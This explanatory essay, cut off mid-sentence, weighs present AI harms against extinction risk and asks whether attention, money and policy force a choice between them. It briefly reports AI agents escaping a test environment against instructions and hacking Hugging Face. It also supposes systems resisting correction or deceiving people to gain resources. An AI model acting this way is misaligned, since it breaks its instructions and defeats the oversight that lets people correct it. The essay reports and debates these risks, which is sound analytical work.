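# Must We Choose Among AI Risks? Trade-offs in Attention, Money and Policy

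## What the dispute is about and what counts as a trade-off

Artificial intelligence (AI) already harms people, and many researchers think it could one day do far worse, even cause human extinction. People who worry about AI disagree about which of these harms should take priority, and about whether anyone has to choose. The second disagreement is easy to miss because many public arguments assume an answer to it. For example, a critic who calls extinction a "distraction" assumes that concern for one harm takes attention or resources away from the other.

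### Two clusters, and some risks between them

Present harms are those that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, fraud, loss of privacy and displaced work. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, give two examples. The Dutch tax authority, relying on risk profiles from AI systems, wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and pushed them into poverty by demanding large repayments. A system meant to allocate health care by need used past spending to estimate need. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients, so the system discriminated against them.

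Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) describes two routes to it. In the first, someone uses AI to make a biological or chemical weapon, or causes an accident with it. In the second, an AI system pursues a goal its makers never meant, which could happen because nobody knows how to write down everything people want. Staying switched on and gathering resources help with almost any goal, so such a system would have reason to resist correction, and it might succeed if it were much more capable than its makers.

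Writers on all sides use the terms for severe risks loosely. Some reserve "catastrophic risk" for very large harm short of extinction, though their thresholds vary. Others, as Swoboda and colleagues point out, treat "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" as synonyms.

Several serious risks don't fit neatly into either cluster. Researchers have shown that an AI system for designing medicines could also propose thousands of possible chemical weapons. The tool already exists, so the worry isn't remote, but the attack is still in the future, and it could kill many people without threatening the species. Concentrated power is just as hard to place. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, list it among the ongoing harms. Judging by the history of technology, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really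 an Urgent Priority?*, think the greatest dangers come from the people who control it. But concentrated power can last for generations, so a person who cares mainly about humanity's distant future has reason to worry about it too.

The division predates today's AI systems. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, traces one side to early researchers such as I. J. Good, who warned in 1965 that machines able to improve themselves might leave human intelligence far behind. When the first predictions of human-level machines failed, most of the field turned to systems for particular tasks, and many researchers came to think that talk of general intelligence made them look less respectable. Baum calls the two camps "futurists" and "presentists".

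They had little reason to fight until the 2010s. Then deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, put AI into widespread use and made the old forecasts look less fanciful. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, several celebrities took up its warning, and a backlash followed. Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, wrote in *The New York Times* in 2016 that the hand-wringing was "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Andrew Ng, another AI researcher, compared the worry to fretting about overpopulation on Mars. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh described two seemingly separate communities of researchers and argued that the separation was a mistake.

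### What "near-term" and "long-term" run together

The usual names for the two clusters, "near-term" and "long-term", are ambiguous. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that authors were using them to answer four separate questions: how capable the AI system is, when its effects on society arrive, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. One author they cite defined near-term issues by date, as those society faces today, but long-term issues by technology, as those that depend on much more advanced AI. Each question also has a range of answers, while the labels allow only two. A rough rating of four cases shows how an issue can be near-term on one question and long-term on another.

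| Harm | System behind it | When people feel it | Certainty | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful accusations of fraud | Existing | Now | Documented | Tens of thousands of families |
| Lasting change in norms of privacy | Existing | Over decades | Plausible, hard to measure | Whole societies |
| AI-assisted chemical or biological attack | Existing or somewhat better | Unknown | Uncertain | Possibly mass deaths |
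| AI system beyond human control | Far more capable | Unknown, perhaps within decades | Disputed | Everyone |

The top and bottom rows are the familiar clusters. Prunkl and Whittlestone feared that the two labels had led researchers to neglect cases like the second row, where current systems have effects that appear slowly and are hard to reverse.

The labels also lead people to argue about the wrong thing. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni tried to rebut Bostrom with a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI any time soon. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell answered that Bostrom's case did not depend on its being imminent. On Prunkl and Whittlestone's reading, Etzioni and Bostrom disagreed about whether work on the problem today was important and had any chance of success, and they could have disagreed about that even if they had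 agreed on the date.

People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about priorities because their values differ. Someone who thinks the worst-off should be helped first will probably work on discrimination, whatever the forecasts for advanced AI. Someone who gives future people the same weight as the living will be drawn to work on any risk that might prevent those people from existing. Baum finds it ironic that this second view rests on the same principle of equality that makes racial bias wrong, yet can lead its holders to ignore racial bias.

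The four questions are not fully independent, because the most extreme harms are speculative and most well-understood harms are smaller. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that this tension drives much of the dispute, and it does explain more than differences in timing can. Timing has also become a worse way to divide the risks. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) argue in *Views on AI aren't binary* that "near-term" is a poor name for bias and inequality, which will be around for the foreseeable future, while systems that people fail to control may do serious damage within a decade. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2023 that AI might broadly surpass human cognitive abilities in five to twenty years, which would be 2028 at the earliest.

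### 2023 and the word "priority"

Until 2023 this was largely an argument among specialists. On 28 March of that year the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it. Three days after publication, Gebru and colleagues, whose research the letter cited, replied that they agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but that it addressed none of the harms already under way. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter "asserts a set of priorities" that benefits the institute's supporters.

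On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

Read literally, the sentence ranks nothing above anything else. The signatories wrote "a" priority and put it "alongside" others. They did not mention present harms from AI, even to call them less important. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, added in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that it was crucial to address the harm people were already experiencing. But giving one problem priority usually means putting it ahead of others, and critics read the statement as a ranking. Lazar and colleagues took "global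 priorities" to mean humanity's most important and most urgent problems, and denied that extinction from AI was urgent enough to qualify. They argued that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads among them should shut down their data centres at once, and that if they did not believe it, other risks from AI were more pressing.

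Brauner and Chan, who helped word the statement and collect signatures, report that the most common objection they heard was that it distracted from present harms. Blake Richards and his co-authors argued in Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that researchers could reduce the risk by working on tangible problems, without declaring it a global priority. In June the journal *Nature* sided with the critics, using an editorial headline to call for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI posed risks today. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, found it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about two things at once.

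### Four things that people call a trade-off

Whether the gum reply works depends on what the two worries are supposed to compete for. Krakovna (2018) had asked that question five years earlier in *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, which considered media attention, funding and talent. Her list covers two of the things people mean by a trade-off, but there are at least two more.

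The simplest kind of trade-off comes from a shared budget. A foundation cannot spend the same grant money twice, and a researcher who spends a year on methods for controlling advanced AI does not spend that year auditing hiring software. These are trade-offs only if the money or the researcher could have gone to either use. In 2018, Krakovna thought this was rarely the case because the donors and researchers on each side had different motives. She spoke of "two growing pies" with little overlap.

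Attention works differently because it isn't allocated in fixed amounts, and interest in one story can create interest in the next. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?*, borrows two terms from economics. Two concerns are complements if more of one raises demand for the other, and substitutes if it lowers that demand. Reports of police brutality probably make readers more willing to believe that officers also fabricate evidence, so those concerns are complements. Alexander mocks the idea that present and future risks from AI should be the rare pair of substitutes. This shifts the burden of proof to those who claim a trade-off, but it doesn't measure what readers or legislators do.

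A measure that lowers one risk can also raise another, which is called a risk-risk trade-off. Some critics of the existential-risk camp say this of strict rules for advanced AI. The rules might make a dangerous system less likely, but large companies can afford the paperwork and small rivals cannot, so power that is already too concentrated becomes more so. More money would not resolve this kind of conflict. Swoboda and colleagues mention a different case, in which removing bias and toxic language from training data helps with present harms but may do nothing about extinction. That measure does not raise the second risk, so the only loss is the resources spent on it.

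The last sense of "trade-off" is rivalry between the groups that speak for each risk. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) describes battles among "deeply divided factions" behind the public testimony and manifestos. When officials act on one group's warning, its members gain standing, and their other opinions get more of a hearing too. Bristow and colleagues record the resentment this has caused among people who had worked for years on discrimination by algorithms, some of whom had harmed their careers by doing so, and who then saw newcomers to the public debate receive the invitations. Spokespeople for two risks can compete for the same seat on a panel even when efforts to address those risks are entirely compatible. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (2025), Carlini was still asking the two coalitions to stop fighting each other.

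### Fixed totals and next-best uses

Seats on a panel are zero-sum because their number is fixed, so one more for one group means one fewer for the rest. Opportunity cost is a weaker and much more common condition. It is the value of the best alternative someone gives up by using a resource, and it exists even when the total supply of the resource is growing.

Suppose a foundation spends $100 million on AI risks in one year, with $60 million going to present harms and $40 million to extinction risk. The next year it spends $200 million, with $90 million going to present harms and $110 million to extinction risk. The share for present harms has dropped from 60 to 45 per cent, but the amount has risen by half. Whether work on present harms lost anything depends on the comparison. It received $30 million more than the year before, but $30 million less than the $120 million it would have received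 if the foundation had kept its old proportions. And if the extra $70 million for extinction risk came from a donor who would otherwise have funded pandemic preparedness, work on present harms lost nothing, because it would have received $90 million either way.

The foundation's money was therefore not zero-sum over the two years, but it was within the second year, once the $200 million was settled. People who point to growing totals and people who point to the next grant can both be right, because the second group is talking about the margin, the next unit of money or effort. A decision-maker controls only the margin, and what the next million achieves (its marginal return) may be far from the average for the millions before it.

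This matters for the distraction argument, the claim that talk of existential risk draws attention or resources away from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues rightly object that attention and resources are not always zero-sum, but the argument doesn't require a fixed total. It requires only that some of the effort now spent on extinction risk would otherwise have gone to present harms. Its defenders have to show this, since the effort might have gone to something else entirely. Baum observes that for people moved by humanity's long-term future, advanced AI competes with nuclear war and global warming, not with present-day AI. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander makes the general point with vineyards and space programmes, which both use land, labour and capital but which nobody thinks of as rivals.

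People who accept all these distinctions still hold four different views. Some put present harms first, because the suffering is known and talk of extinction draws attention away from it. Others put extinction first, because a loss so large and permanent can outweigh the rest even at a modest probability. A third group, including Brauner and Chan, thinks both can be addressed together, because commercial pressure, weak accountability and unreliable systems underlie both present and future harms. A fourth group thinks the concerns are compatible and the real conflict is over proposed remedies.

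## The case for putting present harms first

People who want present harms to come first usually make two claims together. The first is that present harms deserve priority because researchers have documented them, their victims are identifiable, and governments can already act on them. The second, the distraction argument, is that talk of extinction takes attention or resources from those harms. Either claim can be true without the other. A health minister can rank cancer above a rare tropical disease without believing that charities for the rare disease take resources from cancer wards. Someone who puts extinction first could accept that warnings about it have crowded out work on bias and still think the warnings were justified.

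### Harms with a record

*AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, in Scientific American, begins its list of harms with wrongful arrests, expanding surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, responded to Geoffrey Hinton's warnings by pointing out that experts had described AI's present risks for years, and that these were "real and here now, not in a science fiction future".

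People who put present harms first don't think they are choosing small harms over large ones. The computer scientist Joy Buolamwini criticises the focus on existential risk in her book *Unmasking AI* (2023), and her own examples of harm range from lethal weapons to structural violence. Swoboda and colleagues fault her for not separating these kinds of harm, but her examples do show that present harms need not be minor.

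Branko Marcetic goes further in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026). In the spring of 2026 an American military analyst used a chatbot to write a report on the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot falsely listed components for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military prepared to board the ship, and planes had already taken off when officials discovered the mistake. Marcetic also partly blames the military's trust in Maven, Palantir's AI tool, for an attack that killed scores of Iranian schoolgirls. Staff had reportedly cut the work of choosing targets from hours to a few minutes, assuming that the tool would catch any errors.

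Marcetic argues that AI is dangerous now because it makes mistakes and people trust it anyway, though he doesn't dismiss the danger of a future superintelligence. His story of the ship also doesn't fit neatly into the usual division between present harms and future catastrophes. The system was an ordinary chatbot, but the war it nearly caused between two nuclear powers could have killed as many people as most of the scenarios that worry people who focus on future AI.

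A second reason to put present harms first is that people know what to do about them. Richards and his co-authors point out in Noema that forecasts about AI get less reliable the further ahead they reach, so planning around distant ones is impractical. Schools and employers, they say, can teach people to recognise manipulation by AI, as they already do with fraudulent emails. Guessing how a superintelligent system might manipulate people could be interesting, but in their view it yields no concrete measures.

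Lazar and colleagues also argue from competence, asking why anyone would trust society to handle the risks of future AI if it won't do the hard work on the risks it already has. They want institutions that reduce today's harms and can also respond to new ones. This is a good reason to begin with present harms. But if governments have failed to stop discriminatory software, which they understand fairly well, a person might become more worried about advanced AI and want preparations for it to start earlier.

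In its position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decisions, uses rights to argue for putting present harms first. On the view it favours, benefits to others, however many, cannot justify violating one person's basic rights. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to act against discrimination regardless of any forecast about superintelligence. AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously but objects to making artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level ability across most tasks, the sole focus.

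### Can the larger risk wait?

One objection is that a risk can be urgent before it has hurt anyone. A town, for example, has to build its flood wall in the dry season. Lazar and colleagues assumed in 2023 that dangerous AI was some way off and would need a scientific advance that nobody could predict.

Richards and his co-authors argue that an AI system that killed everyone would destroy its own support, because it depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs. That dependence would end only if machines ran the whole economy, from mining to power stations. A system could also kill on a huge scale if governments gave it control of weapons of mass destruction. They expect both developments to take time and people to see them coming, so society could give preventing extinction a higher priority when it reached one of these "checkpoints". They compare the risk to that of an asteroid strike,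 which could also end the species and on which governments spend relatively little.

The asteroid comparison is weaker than it looks, because astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth and nobody has a similar record for advanced AI. Calling the AI risk very unlikely is therefore itself a long-range forecast, which the same authors distrust. Swoboda and colleagues also doubt the later checkpoints, because a system much more capable than people might get resources by persuading or deceiving them. Richards and his co-authors anticipated the point about persuasion and proposed addressing it by working on the manipulation that AI already makes possible. That would help if defences against today's scams also worked against a far more capable system, which no one has been able to test.

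Price and Connelly made a related complaint about *Nature*'s June 2023 editorial. They argued that an influential journal should consider what happens if it is wrong, and that *Nature* had not. Underrating the risk of extinction would indeed be the worse error, because it might be impossible to correct, whereas overrating present harms would only have led readers to spend some extra time on a worthwhile problem.

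The ranking claim is more modest than its headlines suggest. Richards and his co-authors grant that superintelligent AI could cause extinction, and they don't want research on that risk to stop. They expect some of that research, such as work on detecting manipulative behaviour in AI systems, to be useful soon. They deny only that the risk belongs with climate change, nuclear war and pandemics among the world's highest priorities.

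### How warnings might take something away

Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies the social effects of AI, made the distraction argument when the pause letter appeared in March 2023. She said the letter's focus on hypothetical risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". Critics agree that regulation and enforcement lose out, but they explain why in several ways.

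The simplest explanation, given in BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024), is that bias and loss of privacy look trifling next to the end of humanity, so people stop caring about them. Richards and his co-authors argue instead that capacity is limited, because governments can pass only so many laws in a year and academics can study only so many risks. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so a whole society can end up focused on the same thing.

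The Noema essay then claims that putting existential risk first may weaken work on known harms, but that "the converse is not true". Limited attention can't establish this asymmetry by itself, because an hour that a legislator spends on bias is also an hour not spent on extinction. The claim needs the further premise that solving present problems makes extinction less likely, while rules written for superintelligence may fit present problems badly. The essay does take this view, but it concerns how the problems are connected, and a person could accept all the essay's points about attention and still reject it.

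*Nature*'s editors were more concerned with who benefits and who gets heard. In the passages that the AI Now Institute reproduces, they argue that the image of an all-powerful machine drives countries to compete to build it, which encourages investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. They also object that a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominates the conversation. Amba Kak, the institute's director, told them that industry letters were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert". The editors wanted the British government's forthcoming AI summit to include researchers who study harm and people from the communities at risk. Marginal Revolution's *Nature on AGI risk* (2023) quotes that request disapprovingly and complains that the editors dismissed the larger risk without engaging with it.

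A law professor, writing in Undark, gives two reasons why companies might like to talk about extinction risk. The first is that fixing biased or error-prone systems costs money and annoys shareholders, whereas the professor suspects that "mitigating the risk of extinction" would mean vague white papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic laboratories, which would cost very little by comparison. The second is that the warning advertises the product, because a technology that could end humanity must be powerful. The professor thinks most signatories of the 2023 extinction statement were sincere, and accepts that society could in theory attend to both present harms and extinction risk. But the professor concludes that money and attention are finite in practice, so devoting them to one leaves less for the other.

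According to AlgorithmWatch, work on accountability today and research on long-term safety could in theory inform each other. It argues that this stops working when people multiply a small probability of extinction by a practically infinite number of future lives, because no present harm can match the result. It adds that the probabilities come from polls of experts about something that has never happened, unlike the frequencies of coin tosses, which anyone can observe. It also suspects that the method neglects risks with long causal chains. For example, human rights violations might erode democracy, and a society without working institutions might then be unable to deal with any existential threat. AlgorithmWatch admits that showing such a bias would take empirical research.

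These are different causal claims, so they need different evidence. A survey of newspaper readers could show whether people care less about bias after reading about extinction, but not whom a government invites to a summit or why an investor buys shares.

### The revival in September 2026

The argument became prominent again after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Coxon wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade ends. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher who remained at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10 per cent. Shortly before, the public had learned that a large group of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped a test environment, reached the open internet against instructions and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share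 AI models.

Critics in 2026 are more willing to believe that the alarm is sincere. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, accepts that Coxon and Hubinger were acting in good faith, though he thinks Hubinger's number had no basis and faults journalists for not asking about it. He cites the science policy specialist Jack Stilgoe, who has said that claims about existential threats may create a smokescreen for real dangers "whether intentionally or not". The dangers Ball lists include fraud, child sexual abuse images, breach of artists' copyright and deepfakes that subvert elections. A month later, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball put more of the blame on the industry. He argues that AI companies have set the terms of the debate and ruthlessly exploited how badly equipped public discussion is to question technologists'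 claims.

In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that the main damage from warnings of human extinction is financial and political. He credits Coxon with revealing what people inside the AI companies think, but he believes that a decade of such warnings has made those companies richer and more powerful, because venture capitalists "toss in billions more" each time. On this account, the warnings have drawn attention from a present harm, the concentration of power, and have also made it worse.

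Richard Seymour makes a similar case in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He borrows the word "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel, a scholar of technology, who defined it as criticism that both feeds on hype and feeds it. Seymour also explains how sincere people can justify building something they fear by its very danger, reasoning that if they don't build it carefully, someone worse will build it carelessly. Timnit Gebru was less charitable about the executives in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), where she accused them of marketing unreliable systems as superintelligent while lobbying for self-regulation to avoid liability under existing laws.

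Some of the strongest resistance to these critics came from the left, where many of them also place themselves. Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, concedes that the industry exaggerates and that earlier predictions of doom failed. But a warning can still be true when earlier ones were false or when it is good for business, so each one needs to be checked. Phillips notes that many of the people asking for precautions have no obvious stake in the hype, among them independent academics and the governor of the Bank of England, who has warned of risks to the banking system.

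The two sides interpret the Hugging Face episode differently. Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who blamed poor security. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking, and its engineers had accidentally left the system a route to the internet. Ball writes that people could have switched the system off at any time if they had been paying attention. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall reports that security experts take a similar view and think the incidents on record call for tighter oversight, not panic.

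This diagnosis supports the ranking claim, since bad security is a present problem with known remedies. It offers less reassurance about the checkpoints that Richards and his co-authors described, because a checkpoint protects people only if somebody is watching it, and in this case the operators weren't watching.

AlgorithmWatch's main criticism, that a tiny probability looks important only when multiplied by an imaginary future population, also doesn't apply to Hubinger's estimate. A 10 per cent chance within ten years isn't tiny, and it mostly concerns people who are already alive, so it is alarming even without counting future generations. AlgorithmWatch can still object that the figure is one person's judgement.

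### The argument, premise by premise

Critics have mostly made the distraction argument in newspapers and interviews, where people rarely spell out their premises. Swoboda and colleagues tried to do it for them. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. Their reconstruction runs as follows:

1. Discussion of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment. It leads technology executives to dominate public discussion of policy while they argue for self-regulation. It leads companies to frame the debate around future risks. And it leads politicians to concentrate legislation on future AI.
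2. If the discussion has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from addressing those harms.

For each effect they ask whether it occurs, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would take anything from present harms.

**Hype and investment.** Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that fear of extinction caused this. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT excited investors, and the investment then worried people. They add that more money could pay for work on both kinds of risk. Their explanation is plausible for the boom as a whole, and it weakens Marcus's argument, since investors had many other reasons to spend. But it covers only the period after ChatGPT. According to Seymour, fear of dangerous AI was part of the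 justification for founding OpenAI in 2015. If so, the warnings helped to create one of the leading companies, whatever effect they later had on its share of the investment.

**Executives in charge of the discussion.** Swoboda and colleagues reply that academics, politicians and philanthropists also signed the 2023 extinction statement. They argue that executives were prominent in policy debates long before it because they have money and power. They add that executives in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, played risks down, and that talk of extinction, if anything, strengthens the case for regulation. The comparison with tobacco helps their case less than it seems to, because a company can play down harms that are expensive to fix while drawing attention to one that is easy to discuss, as the professor in Undark suspects companies of doing. A call for regulation doesn't settle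 the matter either. Lazar and colleagues feared that rules written around rogue AI would cement the power of the executives asking for them.

Events in September 2026 support the objection better than the 2023 statement did. Phillips reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans to regulate AI by law rather than rely on self-regulation. Their bill would permanently ban the development of superintelligent AI and pause advanced research until the United States had a strict safety regime.

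**Corporate framing.** The objection here rests on two examples from 2024. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate and biased pictures, its chief executive called them "unacceptable" and the company took the feature offline. Whistleblowers at OpenAI alleged that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from reporting safety risks to regulators, which suggests that it wanted less talk about danger of any kind. A further objection is that it would be foolish for a company to frighten the public about its own product. Two episodes can't establish how an industry talks, though, and Ball describes a kind of framing that the reconstruction leaves out. News reports described OpenAI's system as having "gone rogue", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei talked about AI agents as though they were a natural phenomenon, like a virus. Both were discussing the present, but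 in words that moved responsibility away from the companies.

**Legislation about the future.** In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. President Biden's 2023 executive order covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. These examples show that politicians had not stopped addressing present harms, but the evidence ends in 2024 and doesn't show what they would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. The Sanders and Casar plan fits the critics' description better than these examples do, although a plan for one bill is little evidence of how legislators approach the rest of their work.

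Two of the critics' four effects are therefore hard to reconcile. If talk of extinction mainly helps companies avoid regulation, it should not also produce proposals to ban their most ambitious product. Different listeners may react differently, but then the critics need to say which reaction matters more.

Swoboda and colleagues challenge the second premise with early evidence, including internet search data, that interest in present harms held steady or grew as concern about extinction rose. They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported. But they concede that the four effects could cause some distraction, if not a significant amount, "in principle and in practice". For instance, a company could cause it by talking only about hypothetical systems while explicitly playing down the harms of existing ones.

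That concession matters because many critics need only "some". The reconstruction also leaves out two of the most common versions of the argument. One is that bias looks trivial next to catastrophe, and the other is that legislators have a limited number of hours in a year. Neither depends on investment, executives or corporate messages, so a critic could give up all four effects and still hold either view.

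### Rivalry, or disbelief

Some people who fear extinction from AI think the complaint that extinction talk is a distraction is really about status. They find this an odd complaint to make about a neighbouring problem. Campaigners for methadone clinics may well call the war on drug cartels a distraction, but they seldom say it of poverty relief, which also takes money and attention, because supporters of poverty relief are usually their allies and supporters of the drug war usually are not. On this account, critics of extinction talk see the people behind it as rivals, who gain standing whenever politicians act on their warnings. If the critics believe those rivals care little about bias or fraud, they will expect the causes they care about to suffer as well. They need not reason this way consciously.

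The critics have a good answer. To a person who thinks a risk is fictional, any attention to it is wasted. Suppose a campaigner against police corruption finds the newspapers full of fears that demons have possessed the police, and interviewers now want to ask about demons. The campaigner will call this a distraction because he thinks the demons aren't real, not out of rivalry.

A defender of the status account can reply that a campaigner who saw the demon-hunters as allies would be gentler with them. The campaigner would agree that people were right to distrust the police, but would deny the demons and steer the conversation to corruption. Many critics of extinction talk are much harsher. But they can have reasons other than status for being harsh. A campaign that ties itself to a false prophecy may lose its credibility when the prophecy fails. And if fear of extinction helped to start OpenAI,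 someone who considers the company harmful has a grievance against the people who spread that fear, regardless of who gets invited to speak.

The distraction argument adds little for critics who think extinction from AI is a fantasy. If they are right, effort spent on preventing it is wasted even if none of that effort would have gone to present harms, so the disagreement is about whether the risk is real. Only critics who think the risk is real but overrated need the distraction argument as a separate objection, including Lazar and colleagues, AlgorithmWatch and probably Marcetic. They have to show that work on extinction risk displaced something useful.

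### What Narayanan took back

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan held that middle position in 2023. When the pause letter appeared, AI Snake Oil, the newsletter he wrote with Sayash Kapoor, published *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. It accepted that misinformation, effects on jobs and safety were real risks but denied that they took the form the letter implied. Techdirt quoted him calling the long-term concerns valid but "repeatedly strategically deployed to divert attention from present harms". Two months later he wrote the essay with Lazar and Howard.

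Narayanan has since said publicly that he was wrong about the distraction argument. He was responding to survey experiments, published in 2025, in which reading about existential risk did not make people less worried about immediate harms. He added that he had changed his mind more than a year before the results came out.

Narayanan also separated two things that the argument might mean. The first is that people who hear about extinction come to care less about bias. The second is that when one advocacy coalition, a group of organisations that tries to influence policy, succeeds, the other loses influence. The experiments test only the first, because readers could go on caring about discrimination while ministers stopped listening to the people who work on it. Narayanan thought that the second fear had not come true either, and that the coalitions for AI safety and AI ethics had benefited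 from each other's work since Biden's 2023 order, although they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

His judgement about the coalitions rests on his reading of American policy and is harder to check than an experiment, but it carries some weight because he had argued the opposite. He withdrew only the distraction argument. The 2023 essay put present harms first because they were urgent and people could already reduce them, and neither reason depends on how talk of extinction affects people's attention.

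## The case for putting extinction risk first

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity with one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the second would be many times worse, although its death toll is only slightly higher, because no one would be born afterwards. Much of the case for putting extinction first comes from this comparison. Supporters can agree that biased software ruins lives today and still argue that extinction would be a far larger loss, that there would be no second chance to prevent it, that too few people work on preventing it, and that safely built advanced AI would help with lesser problems.

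### Scale, and no second attempt

Nick Bostrom quantified Parfit's thought in "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013). He supposes that humanity never leaves Earth, keeps a population of one billion and survives for another billion years. If each person lives for a century, the future holds 10¹⁶ (ten million billion) lives. Bostrom concludes that lowering existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives. Toby Ord reasons similarly in *The Precipice* (2020) and estimates the existential risk from AI over the next century at one in ten.

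People will find numbers like these persuasive only if they think it is a loss when someone never comes to exist, and many don't. Those who don't may still mind that extinction would end every culture and leave everyone's projects unfinished, but that gives them no reason to multiply the loss by 10¹⁶ possible future people.

The permanence of extinction is sometimes given as a separate argument for putting it first. People who count future lives have already included permanence in the size of the loss, which is so large only because it never ends, but permanence also prevents anyone from learning from the mistake. Officials who discover that a fraud detector has accused innocent families can compensate them and replace the system. Nobody could do that after extinction, so precautions have to come before proof that they were needed.

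Some researchers have objected that early precautions are guesswork. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) quotes the computer scientist Michael Littman, who said in 2015 that designing safety mechanisms for AGI was a bit like engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. His point is weaker now that AI agents have escaped a test environment and hacked another company. Researchers can study how existing systems get around controls, although a much more capable system might find ways these studies miss.

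### How unlikely is unlikely enough to ignore?

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) generalises his earlier complaint about *Nature*, arguing that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Hospitals and courts work this way. An emergency department examines many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing a real one is worse than examining someone unnecessarily. A criminal court puts the burden of proof on the prosecution, because convicting an innocent person is worse than letting a guilty one go.

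Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing seven people, after NASA dismissed engineers' warnings about seals stiffened by cold weather. NASA's managers said they aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while the engineers thought the risk was closer to one in 100. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per ten million flights, and Price offers that rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk anyone should accept from a technology that could kill the whole species. By that standard, people who want to set the concern aside need an extremely good argument, and being an expert in AI doesn't excuse them from giving one.

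The rule is hard to dispute as a guide to what deserves attention, but a risk can deserve attention without deserving the largest budget. The rule also applies to nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Price himself asks for a single research community that deals with short-term and long-term risks together, and he doesn't want extinction to crowd out other concerns.

If tiny probabilities count, though, anyone can justify any demand by describing a large enough disaster. Philosophers call this "Pascal's mugging". Price thinks the worry is reasonable but irrelevant here, because the probabilities that experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That answers only part of the worry, because the chance that a particular grant or law prevents a disaster can be tiny even when the chance of the disaster is not. A donor might put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent and the chance that a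 grant prevents it at one in a billion. Multiplying one in a billion by 10¹⁶ future lives gives ten million expected lives saved, but this case for the grant still relies on a tiny probability.

### Good done per dollar

A large problem is a poor use of money if nobody can make progress on it, or if so many people are already working on it that one more makes no difference. A widely used test therefore combines three factors, called scale, neglectedness and tractability. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from an organisation that advises people on careers, defines them so that they multiply to the good done by an extra dollar:

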